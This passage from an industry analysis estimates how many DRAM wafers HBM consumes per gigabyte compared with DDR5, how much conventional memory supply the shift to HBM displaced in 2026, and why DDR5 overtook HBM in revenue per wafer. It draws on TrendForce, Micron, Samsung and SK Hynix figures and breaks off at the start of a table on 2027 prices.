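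At the low end, TrendForce's March 2024 estimates imply a ratio between 1.7 and 2.1. TrendForce did not publish this ratio, which comes from combining HBM's larger die with its lower yield. The table below applies the same yield gap of 20% to 30% to each of the three die comparisons above.

| Comparison | Area per bit | Yield | Base die | Trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM and DDR5, TrendForce's 2024 die sizes | 1.35–1.45 | 1.25–1.43 | not counted | 1.7–2.1 |
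| SK Hynix HBM3 and DDR4, measured densities | 1.85 | 1.25–1.43 | 1.08 | 2.5–2.9 |
| HBM4 and LPDDR5X on 1b | 2.6 | 1.25–1.43 | 1 (foundry) | 3.3–3.7 |

Die size thus accounts for most of the spread between two and four. With measured densities, Micron's figure of three for HBM3E is only slightly high, and a ratio approaching four is plausible for HBM4. These estimates are rough because LPDDR5X stands in for DDR5 and nobody has published a yield gap for HBM4 to replace the 2024 estimate.

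Yield could still change the ratio considerably. Another TrendForce estimate from 2024, reported in I-Connect007's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025*, put the yield of HBM3E's TSV process at only 40% to 60%. If DDR5 yielded 90%, the yield factor would be 1.5 to 2.25, and even with TrendForce's small difference in die size, the ratio would be between 2 and 3.3. The low estimate and Micron's figure could therefore both be sound for the same year, with one based on mature products and the other on HBM3E when it was new.

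Micron has an interest in reporting a high trade ratio, which helps justify HBM's price and supports a forecast Mehrotra gave investors in June 2024. He said HBM would use so much silicon that supply would stay tight for all DRAM, and that tight supply would help the industry recover its profits. The figure for HBM3E was still three in August 2026, which is odd because yields should have improved over the previous two years. Micron may be rounding, or its DDR5 may have improved as fast as its HBM.

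Still, Micron gave the same number well before the shortage, and measured die sizes explain most of the ratio. HBM's shares of wafers and bits in TrendForce's 2026 estimates also imply a ratio of about three. Three is a fair round figure for HBM3E and for the mix of HBM produced in 2026, though probably too low for HBM4.

### Newer generations and taller stacks

HBM4 raises the ratio because its designers used a better process to increase speed instead of capacity. The interface has about 2,000 data connections instead of 1,000, and each die has 256 banks (sections of memory that can work in parallel) instead of 128. Samsung's version has four times as many TSVs as its HBM3E. To make room for them, Samsung moved from the 1a process to 1c, whose smaller cells left more of the die free. In a conventional die, that space would have gone to more memory, but the HBM stack's capacity stayed the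 same, as Jung and colleagues note. The extra connections also enlarge the die, according to TrendForce (2025).

Micron makes HBM4 on 1-beta, the process it already used for HBM3E, but in December 2025 it expected the newer 1-gamma to supply most of its DRAM bits in the second half of 2026. The gap in wafers used per gigabyte is therefore wider when Micron's HBM4 is compared with its 1-gamma DDR5 than with DDR5 made on 1-beta. However, a 1-beta line can't make 1-gamma memory without new equipment, so the 1-beta comparison is the better guide to how much DDR5 Micron would initially get from a wafer moved back from HBM.

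HBM4E should be denser than HBM4. Mujtaba's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* reports that SK Hynix's version has 32-gigabit dies, a third more capacity than HBM4's, for 48 GB in twelve layers. If the die stays the same size, that makes about 0.23 gigabits per square millimetre. But conventional memory will have improved too. Ahmad and colleagues estimate 0.59 for SK Hynix's low-power LPDDR6 on the 1c process, again 2.6 times as dense. On these figures, HBM4E would trail conventional memory in density by about as much as HBM4 does. That fits Sadana's forecast of a wafer ratio of nearly four, provided the yield gap stays near 30%.

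Stack height has only a small effect on wafer use. Going from twelve layers to sixteen raises the wafers needed per good gigabyte by 4% if 99% of bonds succeed, and by 8% if 98% do. If the base die is made on a DRAM line, however, the taller stack saves about 2% by spreading that die over more memory dies. Nvidia's possible return to eight-layer stacks for Rubin Ultra would therefore save only a few per cent of wafers per gigabyte.

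In August 2026, SK Hynix was mass-producing twelve-layer HBM4 and testing a sixteen-layer version with customers, according to Financial News (2026). JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, made sixteen layers easier to fit by raising the permitted stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres, but that still leaves only about 46 micrometres per layer.

SK Hynix presented hybrid bonding at Hot Chips as the promising route to stacks of twenty or more layers, according to ServeTheHome. Hybrid bonding joins the dies directly, without solder bumps, which leaves room for more dies or thicker ones. Patel and colleagues are sceptical. Acceptable yields are hard to reach even for two layers, and the industry has already postponed hybrid bonding more than once. If early yields are poor, twenty-high stacks could raise the trade ratio by much more than the table suggests.

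A denser die doesn't always save wafers. Jung and colleagues propose doubling the memory in a given area by using a smaller cell and moving the control circuits onto a second die, bonded to the first. Accelerators would get more memory in the same space, but both dies would be made with DRAM processes. The design would therefore use two DRAM wafers in place of one, so the number of bits per wafer might hardly change.

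### Wafers or packaging

HBM could also fall short because makers cannot stack it fast enough, which would limit how much it crowds out DDR5. If a maker has only enough TSV and stacking equipment for a certain number of wafers a month, HBM can't take more than that, whatever AI companies offer to pay, and the remaining wafers are free for DDR5. Makers measure their HBM capacity by the number of wafers their TSV equipment can process.

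Packaging limited Micron's HBM output in 2024. TrendForce expected the company to produce about 20,000 HBM wafers a month, roughly half of what the industry had predicted, compared with at least 120,000 each at Samsung and SK Hynix. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* attributed the limit to Micron's inexperience with the TSV process. That September, TrendForce's *Manufacturing of HBM3e 12hi Products Requires Overcoming Learning Curve for Yield Rate* (2024) described fast growth in TSV capacity across the industry, but usable HBM output remained uncertain because manufacturers were still learning to build twelve-high stacks.

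The bonding machines that stack the chips are another weak point. In April 2025 Hanmi, then the dominant supplier of these machines for HBM, withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories after SK Hynix had ordered machines from a rival. Patel and colleagues estimated that without the engineers, within months or even weeks SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its most important products. Hanmi sent them back after receiving a small order.

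A shortage of stacking machines limits how many wafers go into HBM, which leaves more for conventional memory. Low stacking yields have the opposite effect, because the silicon in a failed stack is lost and the maker has to start extra wafers to deliver what it promised. Patel and colleagues observed this at Samsung, which had the worst yields of the three makers. Its losses reduced the industry's supply of usable DRAM and pushed prices up.

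By 2026 wafers seem to have become the tighter limit. Otto reports from Bhatia's remarks that Micron began shipping HBM4 in March and was increasing output about twice as fast as it had for twelve-high HBM3E, with yields improving faster than expected. TrendForce expected HBM to stay short in 2027, partly because of a lack of wafers. Micron also said it needed cleanroom space to meet demand. Fireside Alpha sees heat and packaging as the real bottlenecks ahead, but its argument is more about how much faster and taller HBM can get than about how much of it makers can produce.

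More stacking capacity lets a maker turn more of its wafers into HBM. Micron, for example, is building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore that should add meaningfully to its HBM supply in 2027. Unless wafer supply also grows, each extra gigabyte of HBM from such a plant will leave buyers of conventional memory with about three fewer gigabytes, or closer to four if it is HBM4.

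## How much conventional DRAM the shift to HBM displaced

If HBM had kept the share of wafers it had at the end of 2025, the three big makers could have been producing about 5% more conventional DRAM by the end of 2026. If they had made no HBM at all, they could have produced about 28% more. Conventional output still grew in 2026, probably by about a fifth.

### HBM's share of wafers and bits

In June 2026, TrendForce estimated HBM's share of the three makers' DRAM wafers and its share of the DRAM bits produced. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those shares.

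| End of year | HBM share of wafer input | HBM share of bit supply | Implied trade ratio | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 | 2.3–2.8 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6–3.1 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 | 2.7–3.1 |

At the end of 2026, HBM takes 22% of the wafers and supplies 9% of the bits, or 2.44 points of wafers for each point of bits. Conventional DRAM takes 78% of the wafers and supplies 91% of the bits, or 0.86. Dividing 2.44 by 0.86 gives a trade ratio of about 2.9. If *w* is HBM's share of wafers and *b* its share of bits, the general formula is:

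Implied trade ratio = [*w* ÷ (1 − *w*)] ÷ [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)]

The result is close to Micron's figure of three, but it is rough. The ranges for all three years overlap, so the apparent rise from 2.5 to 2.9 could be due to rounding alone.

The formula also compares HBM with all conventional DRAM, including GDDR7 and DDR4 made on old processes, both of which yield fewer bits per wafer than modern DDR5. Comparing HBM with DDR5 alone would give a higher ratio.

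HBM's long production time has the opposite effect. The HBM that makers deliver at the end of 2026 comes from wafers they started around the middle of the year, when HBM's share was perhaps 20%. Using 20% instead of 22% lowers the ratio to about 2.5. TrendForce may have allowed for this delay, but its June analysis doesn't mention it.

In February, Mochizuki cited slightly higher wafer shares, also from TrendForce, of 19% for 2025 and 23% for 2026. These were shares of "total DRAM wafer output", apparently for whole years, while the June figures are for wafer input at the end of each year. These differences should have made the February figures lower. HBM's share was rising, so an average over the year should be below the year-end figure, and output should lag behind input. If "total" meant the whole industry, it would also include makers such as CXMT and Nanya, which sell little or no HBM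 and would therefore lower its share.

The most likely explanation is that TrendForce lowered its estimates between February and June. HBM4 was late, according to Counterpoint Research's second-quarter review, as reported by GamesBeat. By June, TrendForce also expected makers to divide their wafers between HBM and conventional DRAM according to the HBM prices they could negotiate. Both the February and June estimates put the rise in HBM's share in 2026 at four percentage points.

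### HBM lines at each maker

Estimates of each maker's HBM capacity, in wafers per month, come mostly from the Korean press. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026), published in September, collects several. The 2024 column gives forecasts TrendForce made that year.

| Maker | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | at least 120,000 | | 150,000–200,000 |
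| SK Hynix | at least 120,000 | | 150,000–200,000 |
| Micron | about 20,000 | 40,000–50,000 | about 100,000 by year-end |

Samsung is probably at the bottom of its range. Chosun Daily's sources put its actual use at about 150,000 wafers a month, with half going to HBM4 and most of the rest to twelve-high HBM3E. Korean brokers had estimated about 55,000 wafers a month for Micron in January, according to DIGITIMES, so most of the growth to 100,000 would have to come during 2026.

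The three makers would have capacity for 400,000 to 500,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of the year. If HBM takes up 22% of their DRAM wafers, they would process 1.8 to 2.3 million DRAM wafers a month in total, or fewer if some HBM capacity is idle. HBM's gain of four percentage points in share during 2026 would then equal 73,000 to 91,000 wafers a month. Micron, the smallest of the three, plans to add 50,000 to 60,000, which would be more than half of that gain.

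Wafer counts also don't reflect improvements in yield. Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from around 60% to nearly 80% in six months, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce. If so, Samsung gets about a third more usable HBM4 from the same number of wafers, without reducing its DDR5 output.

### What conventional DRAM lost

If HBM had taken a smaller share of the wafers, makers could have used the freed wafers for conventional DRAM. Assuming the average number of conventional bits per wafer, conventional output would have risen in proportion to the wafers it received. This estimate of lost output doesn't require the trade ratio, which determines how much HBM the makers produced in exchange.

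| End of year | Extra conventional DRAM if makers made no HBM | Extra conventional DRAM if HBM kept its share from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 28% (100 ÷ 78) | 5% (82 ÷ 78) |
| 2027 (forecast) | 43% (100 ÷ 70) | 11% (78 ÷ 70) |

The 28% measures how much capacity HBM takes up. For every 100 bits that the three makers supply at the end of 2026, 91 are conventional DRAM and 9 are HBM. Without HBM, they would supply about 117 bits of conventional DRAM, so making 9 bits of HBM displaces about 26 bits of conventional DRAM.

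The 28% figure is best read as an upper limit on the conventional memory that buyers lost to HBM. It rests on two unlikely assumptions: that the makers would have built just as many production lines without HBM's revenue, and that AI companies would not have bought other kinds of DRAM instead. The figure also doesn't measure what changed in 2026, because HBM already held most of that capacity in 2025.

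A comparison with HBM's share at the end of 2025 better shows what changed in 2026, and it gives 5%. The February estimates give the same result, since 81 divided by 77 is about 1.05. If those shares are whole-year averages, conventional output in 2026 was about 5% lower than it would have been with HBM's 2025 share.

Measured from the end of 2025, however, the loss of conventional DRAM grew gradually. Conventional contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, when the makers had completed little of that year's shift to HBM. By March, that shift could plausibly have reduced conventional supply by at most another one or two per cent. Any effect on prices beyond what that loss would cause must have come from wafers that the makers had moved to HBM earlier, or from buyers who expected supply to get worse.

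The estimated loss is larger when measured from 2024. The 2024 forecasts in the capacity table add up to at least 260,000 HBM wafers a month. If HBM had stayed at that level while total capacity grew to its 2026 size, conventional DRAM output at the end of 2026 would be about 10% to 14% higher. These capacity figures are less reliable than the shares, but around a tenth is a better estimate of the conventional supply lost to the AI boom since 2024 than either 5% or 28%.

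An extra 5% of conventional DRAM would be about 0.6 exabytes a quarter, enough for about 50 million phones with 12 GB each. Counterpoint put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion and the average price at $1.90 per gigabit, as reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. That works out at about 105 billion gigabits, or 13 exabytes, of which about 12 would be conventional. The estimate slightly overstates the loss, because Counterpoint's revenue covers the whole industry and the wafer shares cover only three makers.

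The loss also looks large compared with estimates of the shortage, such as GF Securities' estimate of 4%. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) gives a "sufficiency ratio" of about −1% to −2% for 2026, meaning supply falls short of demand by that much. If HBM had kept its 2025 share of wafers, total bit supply at the end of 2026 would have been about 3% higher, with more conventional memory and less HBM. In theory, that would more than cover the shortfall TrendForce estimates.

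In practice it would have moved part of the shortage to HBM, which AI companies were already short of. The gap TrendForce estimated is also probably smaller than the original one, because high prices had already led some phone and PC makers to buy less. Still, the comparison shows that a shift of four percentage points was large enough to matter in a market this tight.

HBM is expected to displace more conventional DRAM in 2027. If its share of wafers rises from 22% to 30%, as forecast, conventional output at the end of that year will be about a tenth lower than it would have been with the 2026 share, which is twice the effect of a year earlier. The forecast dates from June, before TrendForce warned that wafers for HBM would run short in 2027. If HBM gets less than 30%, the reduction will be smaller.

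### Conventional output still grew

Makers could shift capacity to HBM and still produce more conventional DRAM than in 2025. In December 2025, Micron forecast that the industry's DRAM bit shipments would grow by around 20% in 2026, after demand grew by a percentage in the low 20s in 2025. If total supply grows by 20% and HBM's share of it rises from 8% to 9%, conventional supply grows by about 19% (1.20 × 91 ÷ 92). If HBM had kept its 2025 share of wafers, conventional supply would have grown by about 25%.

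Micron later raised its forecast for DRAM supply growth. Its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), from March, put growth in the low 20s percent, and by June the forecast was in the low to mid 20s, according to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary*. If total supply grew by 23%, conventional supply would grow by about 22%. Micron gains from scarcity, so it had little reason to exaggerate supply. According to TrendForce, output could grow without new factories because manufacturers were getting more wafers from existing ones, moving to denser processes sooner and switching lines between products less often.

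Micron still counts HBM among the causes of slow supply growth. In March, it cited limited cleanroom space, long construction times, HBM's growth and rising trade ratio, and smaller gains in bits per wafer from each new process. In June, Sanjay Mehrotra told investors that HBM "further pressures non-HBM supply", according to Micron's transcript of the call. Micron did not say in either statement that non-HBM supply was falling.

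Counterpoint's widely reported finding that DRAM bit shipments grew by only about 4% in the third quarter of 2026 seems to contradict all this. News stories often put that figure next to the 369% year-over-year rise in revenue, as TechRadar's opening summary does. If the 4% were also a year-over-year figure, Micron's forecasts would be far too high and conventional supply would have grown by only about 3%.

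The 4% is growth over the previous quarter. TechRadar says shipments rose 4% "in the quarter". 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) is clearer because it uses the standard Chinese term for a comparison with the previous quarter and a different term for the yearly rise in revenue. 东方财富网's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元 同比大增369%* (2026) has the same wording and credits the news agency Cailianshe, so the two Chinese reports probably count as one confirmation.

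The revenue figures fit this reading. DRAM revenue rose 24.5% from the second quarter to the third, according to TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq. If suppliers sold 4% more bits, the average price per bit would have risen by about 20%, which is plausible for a quarter when price increases had begun to slow.

Growth of 4% a quarter comes to about 17% over a year, not far below Micron's forecast. Actual growth was less even. TrendForce had expected roughly flat shipments in the first quarter because consumer demand is weak at that time of year, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Micron's DRAM shipments rose by a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter it reported in March. TrendForce expected industry shipments to rise again in the fourth quarter (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*).

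Year-on-year growth in shipments might well be below 20% in the third quarter, because TrendForce recorded unusually large increases at both Samsung and Micron in the third quarter of 2025. Shipments could still grow 20% over the full year, since they were lower in the first half of 2025.

### How fast HBM itself grew

The year-end shares imply that HBM supply grew by about 35% in 2026 (1.20 × 9 ÷ 8), half the 70% growth that TrendForce had forecast for HBM consumption. The late arrival of HBM4 and rounding may each explain part of the gap. If the shares before rounding were 7.5% and 9.5%, growth would be about 52%.

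Much of the rest may arise because the shares compare one December with the next, while the 70% compares one whole year with another. HBM was growing very fast in 2025, so its average share that year must have been well below the 8% it reached by the end. If, for example, the share was 5% at the end of 2024, it would average about 6.5% in 2025 and 8.5% in 2026. With total DRAM output up by 20% to 25%, full-year HBM supply would then grow by around 60%, even though HBM's year-end share rose by only one point.

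Counterpoint's revenue figures also suggest faster growth. HBM revenue nearly doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The average price would have had to rise by about 45% if volume grew by 35%, but by only about 15% if volume grew by 70%. The smaller rise is more plausible because, according to Counterpoint, HBM prices in the second quarter of 2026 were still lower than a year earlier, though more expensive HBM4 could have raised the average quickly. Growth in deliveries may therefore have been closer to 70% than the year-end shares suggest.

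The difference is small for conventional DRAM because HBM is a small part of total bits. If HBM grew by 70% and total output by 20%, conventional output still grew by about 16%. It would have fallen only if total DRAM output had grown by less than about 6%, and no forecast or shipment figure for 2026 is that low.

The extra conventional memory did not reach all buyers equally. In each of the two quarters Micron reported in December and March, its unit serving phone and PC makers shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter, while its unit selling ordinary memory and storage to data centres shipped more. Both units also sell NAND flash, so the figures don't isolate DRAM. Micron expected data centres to take more than half of the industry's DRAM bits for the first time in 2026. Phone makers could therefore find less memory for sale even in a year when world production rose by about a fifth.

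## How HBM and conventional DRAM changed places in profitability

Until late 2025, memory makers earned more from a wafer of HBM than from a wafer of DDR5. From the first quarter of 2026 they earned less from HBM, and at the prices reported for 2027 they probably still will, though the gap should be smaller. The order reversed because buyers had agreed HBM prices for all of 2026 before conventional DRAM prices rose sharply, not because HBM had lost its buyers.

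### Revenue per wafer

A maker that is short of wafers has to compare products by how much money each wafer brings in:

Revenue per wafer = price per gigabit × good gigabits per wafer

Good gigabits are those in products that pass their final tests. The industry quotes prices per gigabit, and eight gigabits make a gigabyte.

Suppose a DDR5 wafer yields 24,000 good gigabits that sell for $0.50 each, for $12,000 in revenue. At a trade ratio of three, an HBM wafer yields only 8,000. If HBM sells for $2.25 per gigabit, 4.5 times the DDR5 price, its wafer brings in $18,000, 50% more than the DDR5 wafer. At three times the DDR5 price, the two wafers bring in the same revenue, and at equal prices the HBM wafer brings in only $4,000.

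HBM therefore has to sell for more than three times the DDR5 price per gigabit to bring in more revenue per wafer than DDR5. More generally, the price multiple has to exceed the trade ratio. The table gives the revenue from an HBM wafer as a percentage of the revenue from a DDR5 wafer.

| HBM price as a multiple of DDR5's | Trade ratio of 2 | Trade ratio of 3 | Trade ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
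| 4.5 | 225% | 150% | 113% |
| 3 | 150% | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Stacking and packaging add to the cost of HBM, so it has to sell for somewhat more to earn the same profit. If they added $4,000 per wafer in the example above, HBM would have to sell for four times the DDR5 price instead of three. This extra cost matters less as memory gets more expensive. With DDR5 at $1 per gigabit, HBM would have to sell for only 3.5 times the DDR5 price.

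### HBM's lead in 2025 and how it ended

In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E still sold for more than four times as much as DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). At a trade ratio of three, an HBM3E wafer brought in at least a third more revenue than a DDR5 wafer. Makers therefore had a financial reason to give wafers to HBM during this period, as the usual explanation of the shortage says. But the advantage was much smaller than the fourfold price suggests, and packaging costs reduced it further.

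DDR5 caught up with HBM within about two quarters. In *Memory Shortages Are Actually So Terrible That Samsung Is Shifting HBM Production*, Zuhair cites DigiTimes figures of about $265 for a 64 GB RDIMM in the third quarter of 2025 and $450 in the fourth. Counterpoint put the price above $900 in the first quarter of 2026. The last column below shows the price per gigabit that HBM would have needed to match DDR5's revenue per wafer, which is three times DDR5's price per gigabit.

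| Quarter | 64 GB RDIMM | Price per gigabit | HBM price needed at a trade ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $265 | $0.52 | $1.55 |
| Q4 2025 | $450 | $0.88 | $2.64 |
| Q1 2026 | over $900 | over $1.76 | over $5.27 |

These figures make DDR5 look slightly better than it is, because server modules usually carry extra chips for error correction. Those chips add up to a quarter more DRAM than the module's rated capacity, and counting them would lower the last column by as much as a fifth.

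HBM prices stayed far below the DDR5 price of early 2026. Four times the mid-2025 DDR5 price would have been about $2 per gigabit. By October 2026, HBM3E was selling for about $1.50 per gigabit, according to *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 快科技. On these rough numbers, DDR5 reached the price of HBM3E in the last months of 2025 and cost far more by the end of March 2026.

TrendForce estimated revenue per wafer from die sizes, yields and prices per gigabit, and reported in June that the 64 GB RDIMM had overtaken HBM in both revenue and profitability in the first quarter of 2026. The RDIMM was among the conventional products in greatest demand, so other types of conventional DRAM may not have passed HBM. The change may have come earlier at Samsung. DigiTimes reported that DDR5 contributed more to Samsung's profit than HBM3E before the end of 2025, with a gross margin of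 75% on RDIMMs, though it may have meant total profit rather than profit per wafer.

### What the makers' margins show

The makers confirmed the reversal in March. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that "non-HBM margins are currently higher than HBM", according to Korean and financial press reports collected in TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026). The same article cites Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, as putting margins at about 60% for HBM and about 80% for standard memory chips.

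Micron publishes gross margins (the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs) for each business unit, including Cloud Memory, the unit that sells HBM. The earlier column below comes from subtracting the increases Micron reported in March.

| Micron unit | September to November 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Memory | 65% | 74% |
| Core Data Center | 51% | 74% |
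| Mobile and Client | 54% | 79% |
| Automotive and Embedded | 45% | 68% |

Cloud Memory, the unit that sells HBM, had a margin eleven points higher than that of the unit that supplies phone and PC makers, but fell behind it within a single quarter. Cloud Memory's margin rose by 9 points, while the other units' margins rose by 23 to 25. The slower rise is consistent with Cloud Memory having already agreed prices for much of its output. The unit also sells conventional DRAM to the largest cloud companies, so the margin on HBM alone was probably below the unit's 74%. Some of the other units' gains came from NAND flash, whose price rose even faster than DRAM's that quarter.

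The difference in profit per wafer is larger than Chey's percentages make it look. If a wafer of either product cost $10,000 to make, HBM at a 60% margin would sell for $25,000 and earn $15,000, while conventional DRAM at an 80% margin would sell for $50,000 and earn $40,000. An HBM wafer costs more because of the stacking, but it would have to cost almost $27,000, or 2.7 times as much as the conventional wafer, to earn the same profit at a 60% margin.

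By the second quarter, HBM sold for close to the same price per bit as conventional DRAM but cost about three times as much to make, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. That cost estimate may be low, because if HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as DDR5 (a trade ratio of three), the extra wafers alone would account for the difference. At that ratio and equal prices per bit, an HBM wafer brings in about a third as much revenue as a DDR5 wafer.

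The TechInsights estimate fits the makers' figures fairly well. If HBM costs three times as much to make per gigabit as conventional DRAM and has a 60% margin, conventional DRAM sold at the same price per gigabit has a margin of about 87%. Micron's company-wide gross margin reached 87% in the quarter to 3 September, according to 鲍's *美光电话会*. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* gives a similar figure for the consumer side.

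In 2026, a memory maker would have earned more by putting one more wafer into DDR5 than into HBM, so it is wrong to call HBM "more profitable" for that year. HBM's 60% margin was still very high for a manufacturer.

### Why HBM prices did not keep up

On its 30 April earnings call, Samsung acknowledged that conventional DRAM was more profitable than HBM and attributed this to HBM's yearly pricing, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. HBM makers agree prices well in advance because they need time to prepare their stacking and packaging lines.

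Customers commit to quantities at the same time. This suits both sides in a normal market, since the buyer is sure of supply and the maker knows it can keep its expensive stacking equipment in use. In a falling market it would also have protected the makers, because HBM would have held its price while DDR5 got cheaper.

The timing of 2026 HBM sales was bad for the three makers. Micron fixed both price and volume when it sold its 2026 HBM in advance. In October 2025, TrendForce expected HBM prices to fall in 2026 because the makers were competing harder to sell HBM3E and buyers already had ample stocks. It expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 18% to 23% in the fourth quarter and said a further upward revision was likely. The price of the RDIMM rose by about 70% that quarter, then doubled in the next.

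The makers had some warning, because the same TrendForce analysis correctly forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in the first quarter of 2026. But few seem to have expected the gap to be so large. A maker that foresaw only a small, temporary loss of profit on HBM could sensibly have signed contracts for the year to keep its place as a supplier to Nvidia and other customers.

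HBM production also contributed to HBM's fall in the ranking. Each wafer that a maker used for HBM left less conventional DRAM on the market, which was one of the reasons conventional DRAM prices rose. As they rose, HBM needed a higher price to justify using the wafer. In the earlier example, HBM sells for 4.5 times as much as DDR5 and brings in 50% more per wafer. If the DDR5 price doubles and the HBM price stays the same, HBM brings in 25% less per wafer than DDR5.

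Such a gap would ordinarily close, because either HBM prices would rise or the makers would move wafers back to DDR5 until its price fell. The yearly contracts ruled out higher HBM prices for 2026 and made it difficult to move wafers back.

### Moves back towards DDR5

The evidence that makers moved production back to conventional DRAM comes mostly from the trade press, and it is weaker than the headlines suggest. Zuhair writes in a headline that Samsung is shifting HBM production to DDR5, but the article, which relies on DigiTimes, describes Samsung as considering the change and "expected" to give more lines to 1c, its newest process. Samsung could use these lines for DDR5, phone memory or graphics memory, but it also makes its HBM4 dies on 1c, so adding a 1c line doesn't necessarily reduce HBM production.

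In April, by contrast, Samsung publicly acknowledged the view that it would be better off in the short term selling mainly server DDR5, but chose what it called a balanced product mix. This doesn't rule out a modest shift, because "balanced" could describe almost any division of wafers. In the third quarter, however, Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the previous quarter and made up 60% of its HBM revenue, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

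In June, industry sources cited by the newspaper Chosun Biz claimed that SK Hynix was delaying the conversion of some HBM3E lines to HBM4, according to Mujtaba's *After Earning Major Profits From HBM*. The company supposedly wanted to sell more general-purpose DRAM, which had higher margins, and saw no need to hurry because its position in HBM was secure. HBM already brought in 40% of its revenue.

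Delaying an upgrade from one generation of HBM to the next does not switch an HBM line to DDR5, although Mujtaba describes it as a return to DDR5. The delay could still free some wafers, because HBM4 dies hold fewer bits for their size than conventional dies and SK Hynix may have planned to expand HBM production along with the upgrade. The report gives no number of wafers.

SK Hynix did not directly address the reversal on its April call but discussed changing the structure of its long-term contracts. Any delay seems to have been short. On 28 October the company expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). It was also hurrying to bring its new M15X plant in Cheongju to full output by year-end to supply more HBM4.

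TrendForce still estimated that HBM's share of the three makers' combined wafers would rise in 2026, from 18% to 22%. Its earlier forecast was 23%. If the two figures are comparable, and if the makers gave up that percentage point of HBM to make more DDR5, conventional output would have gained a little over 1%. The higher profit on DDR5 may have slowed HBM's growth, but it didn't reverse it.

### Why the makers kept supplying HBM

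The contracts are the plainest reason. If a maker had failed to deliver, its customers would have had processors they couldn't finish. A maker could in principle have started fewer HBM wafers for later delivery, but it would have had to break its agreements or persuade customers to accept less HBM when they wanted more.

AI servers also need both kinds of memory. Samsung argued in April that if it shifted too far towards conventional DRAM, a lack of HBM could delay the construction of AI infrastructure and, with it, demand for ordinary server memory. The Korean trade paper The Elec, cited by TrendForce, wrote in March that if Micron shipped only its most profitable products, customers might have to delay their servers, which would hurt Micron's sales. Micron was trying instead to win market share by supplying all the memory a server needs.

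This link between the two products is probably growing stronger. TechInsights describes AI servers moving from about one CPU for every four GPUs towards one per GPU, because AI agents give CPUs more work. Each extra CPU needs its own DDR5 or LPDDR5X. But the argument applies better to the industry as a whole than to any one company. If Samsung had made less HBM, SK Hynix and Micron might have supplied some of the difference, and Samsung could still have sold DDR5 for those servers.

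Samsung also wanted to protect its position in the HBM market, and named long-term customer relationships, growth prospects and technological competitiveness among the reasons for its choice. It had aimed for a share of the HBM market equal to its share of all DRAM, and believes it reached that target in the third quarter. HBM customers test each supplier's product at length before they buy, so a company that cut back on HBM in 2026 for a few quarters of higher profit could have been shut out of the market in 2027.

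The makers had another reason to hold back, though none of them gave it. DDR5 was expensive because it was scarce, and a large shift of wafers would have brought the price down. If the three makers had moved all their HBM wafers to conventional DRAM, they could have made about 28% more of it. A shortfall of a few per cent had helped to double the price, so that much extra supply would probably have made it collapse. The comparison of revenue per wafer therefore holds only for the next few wafers a maker might move. Even one maker making a large shift alone would have lowered the price somewhat, since each of the three has at least a fifth of the market.

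Finally, makers and analysts expected HBM prices to rise in 2027. Samsung predicted in April that the profit gap between HBM and conventional DRAM would shrink significantly that year, and SK Hynix said customers had already requested far more HBM for the next three years than it could make. By June, TrendForce expected 2027 HBM contract prices to be several times higher. A maker could therefore accept lower profits in 2026 to keep its HBM lines running and be ready to sell at the higher prices expected the following year.

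### The 2027 contracts

The high price of DDR5 helped the makers in that round, as Li (2026) noted in July in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*. If an HBM buyer refused to pay more, the maker could now earn more by using the same wafers for server memory. Han (2026), citing industry sources in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, added that HBM4 costs more to make, that Nvidia's Rubin needed a lot of it, and that long-term agreements were tying up more of the world's DRAM capacity. To the extent that those agreements cover conventional DRAM, it has begun to crowd out HBM as well.

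Several estimates of the new prices came out between August and November. *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reports prices for SK Hynix's HBM4 that the American investment bank Cantor gathered from people it met at an industry conference. These contradicted a rumour that SK Hynix had given Nvidia a large discount, to between $2.50 and $3 per gigabit. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites prices per stack from the Korea Economic Daily. TrendForce's estimate, presented in Seoul on 18 November and reported in *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026), has the widest range.

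| Source | Price | Per gigabit |
|---|---|---|
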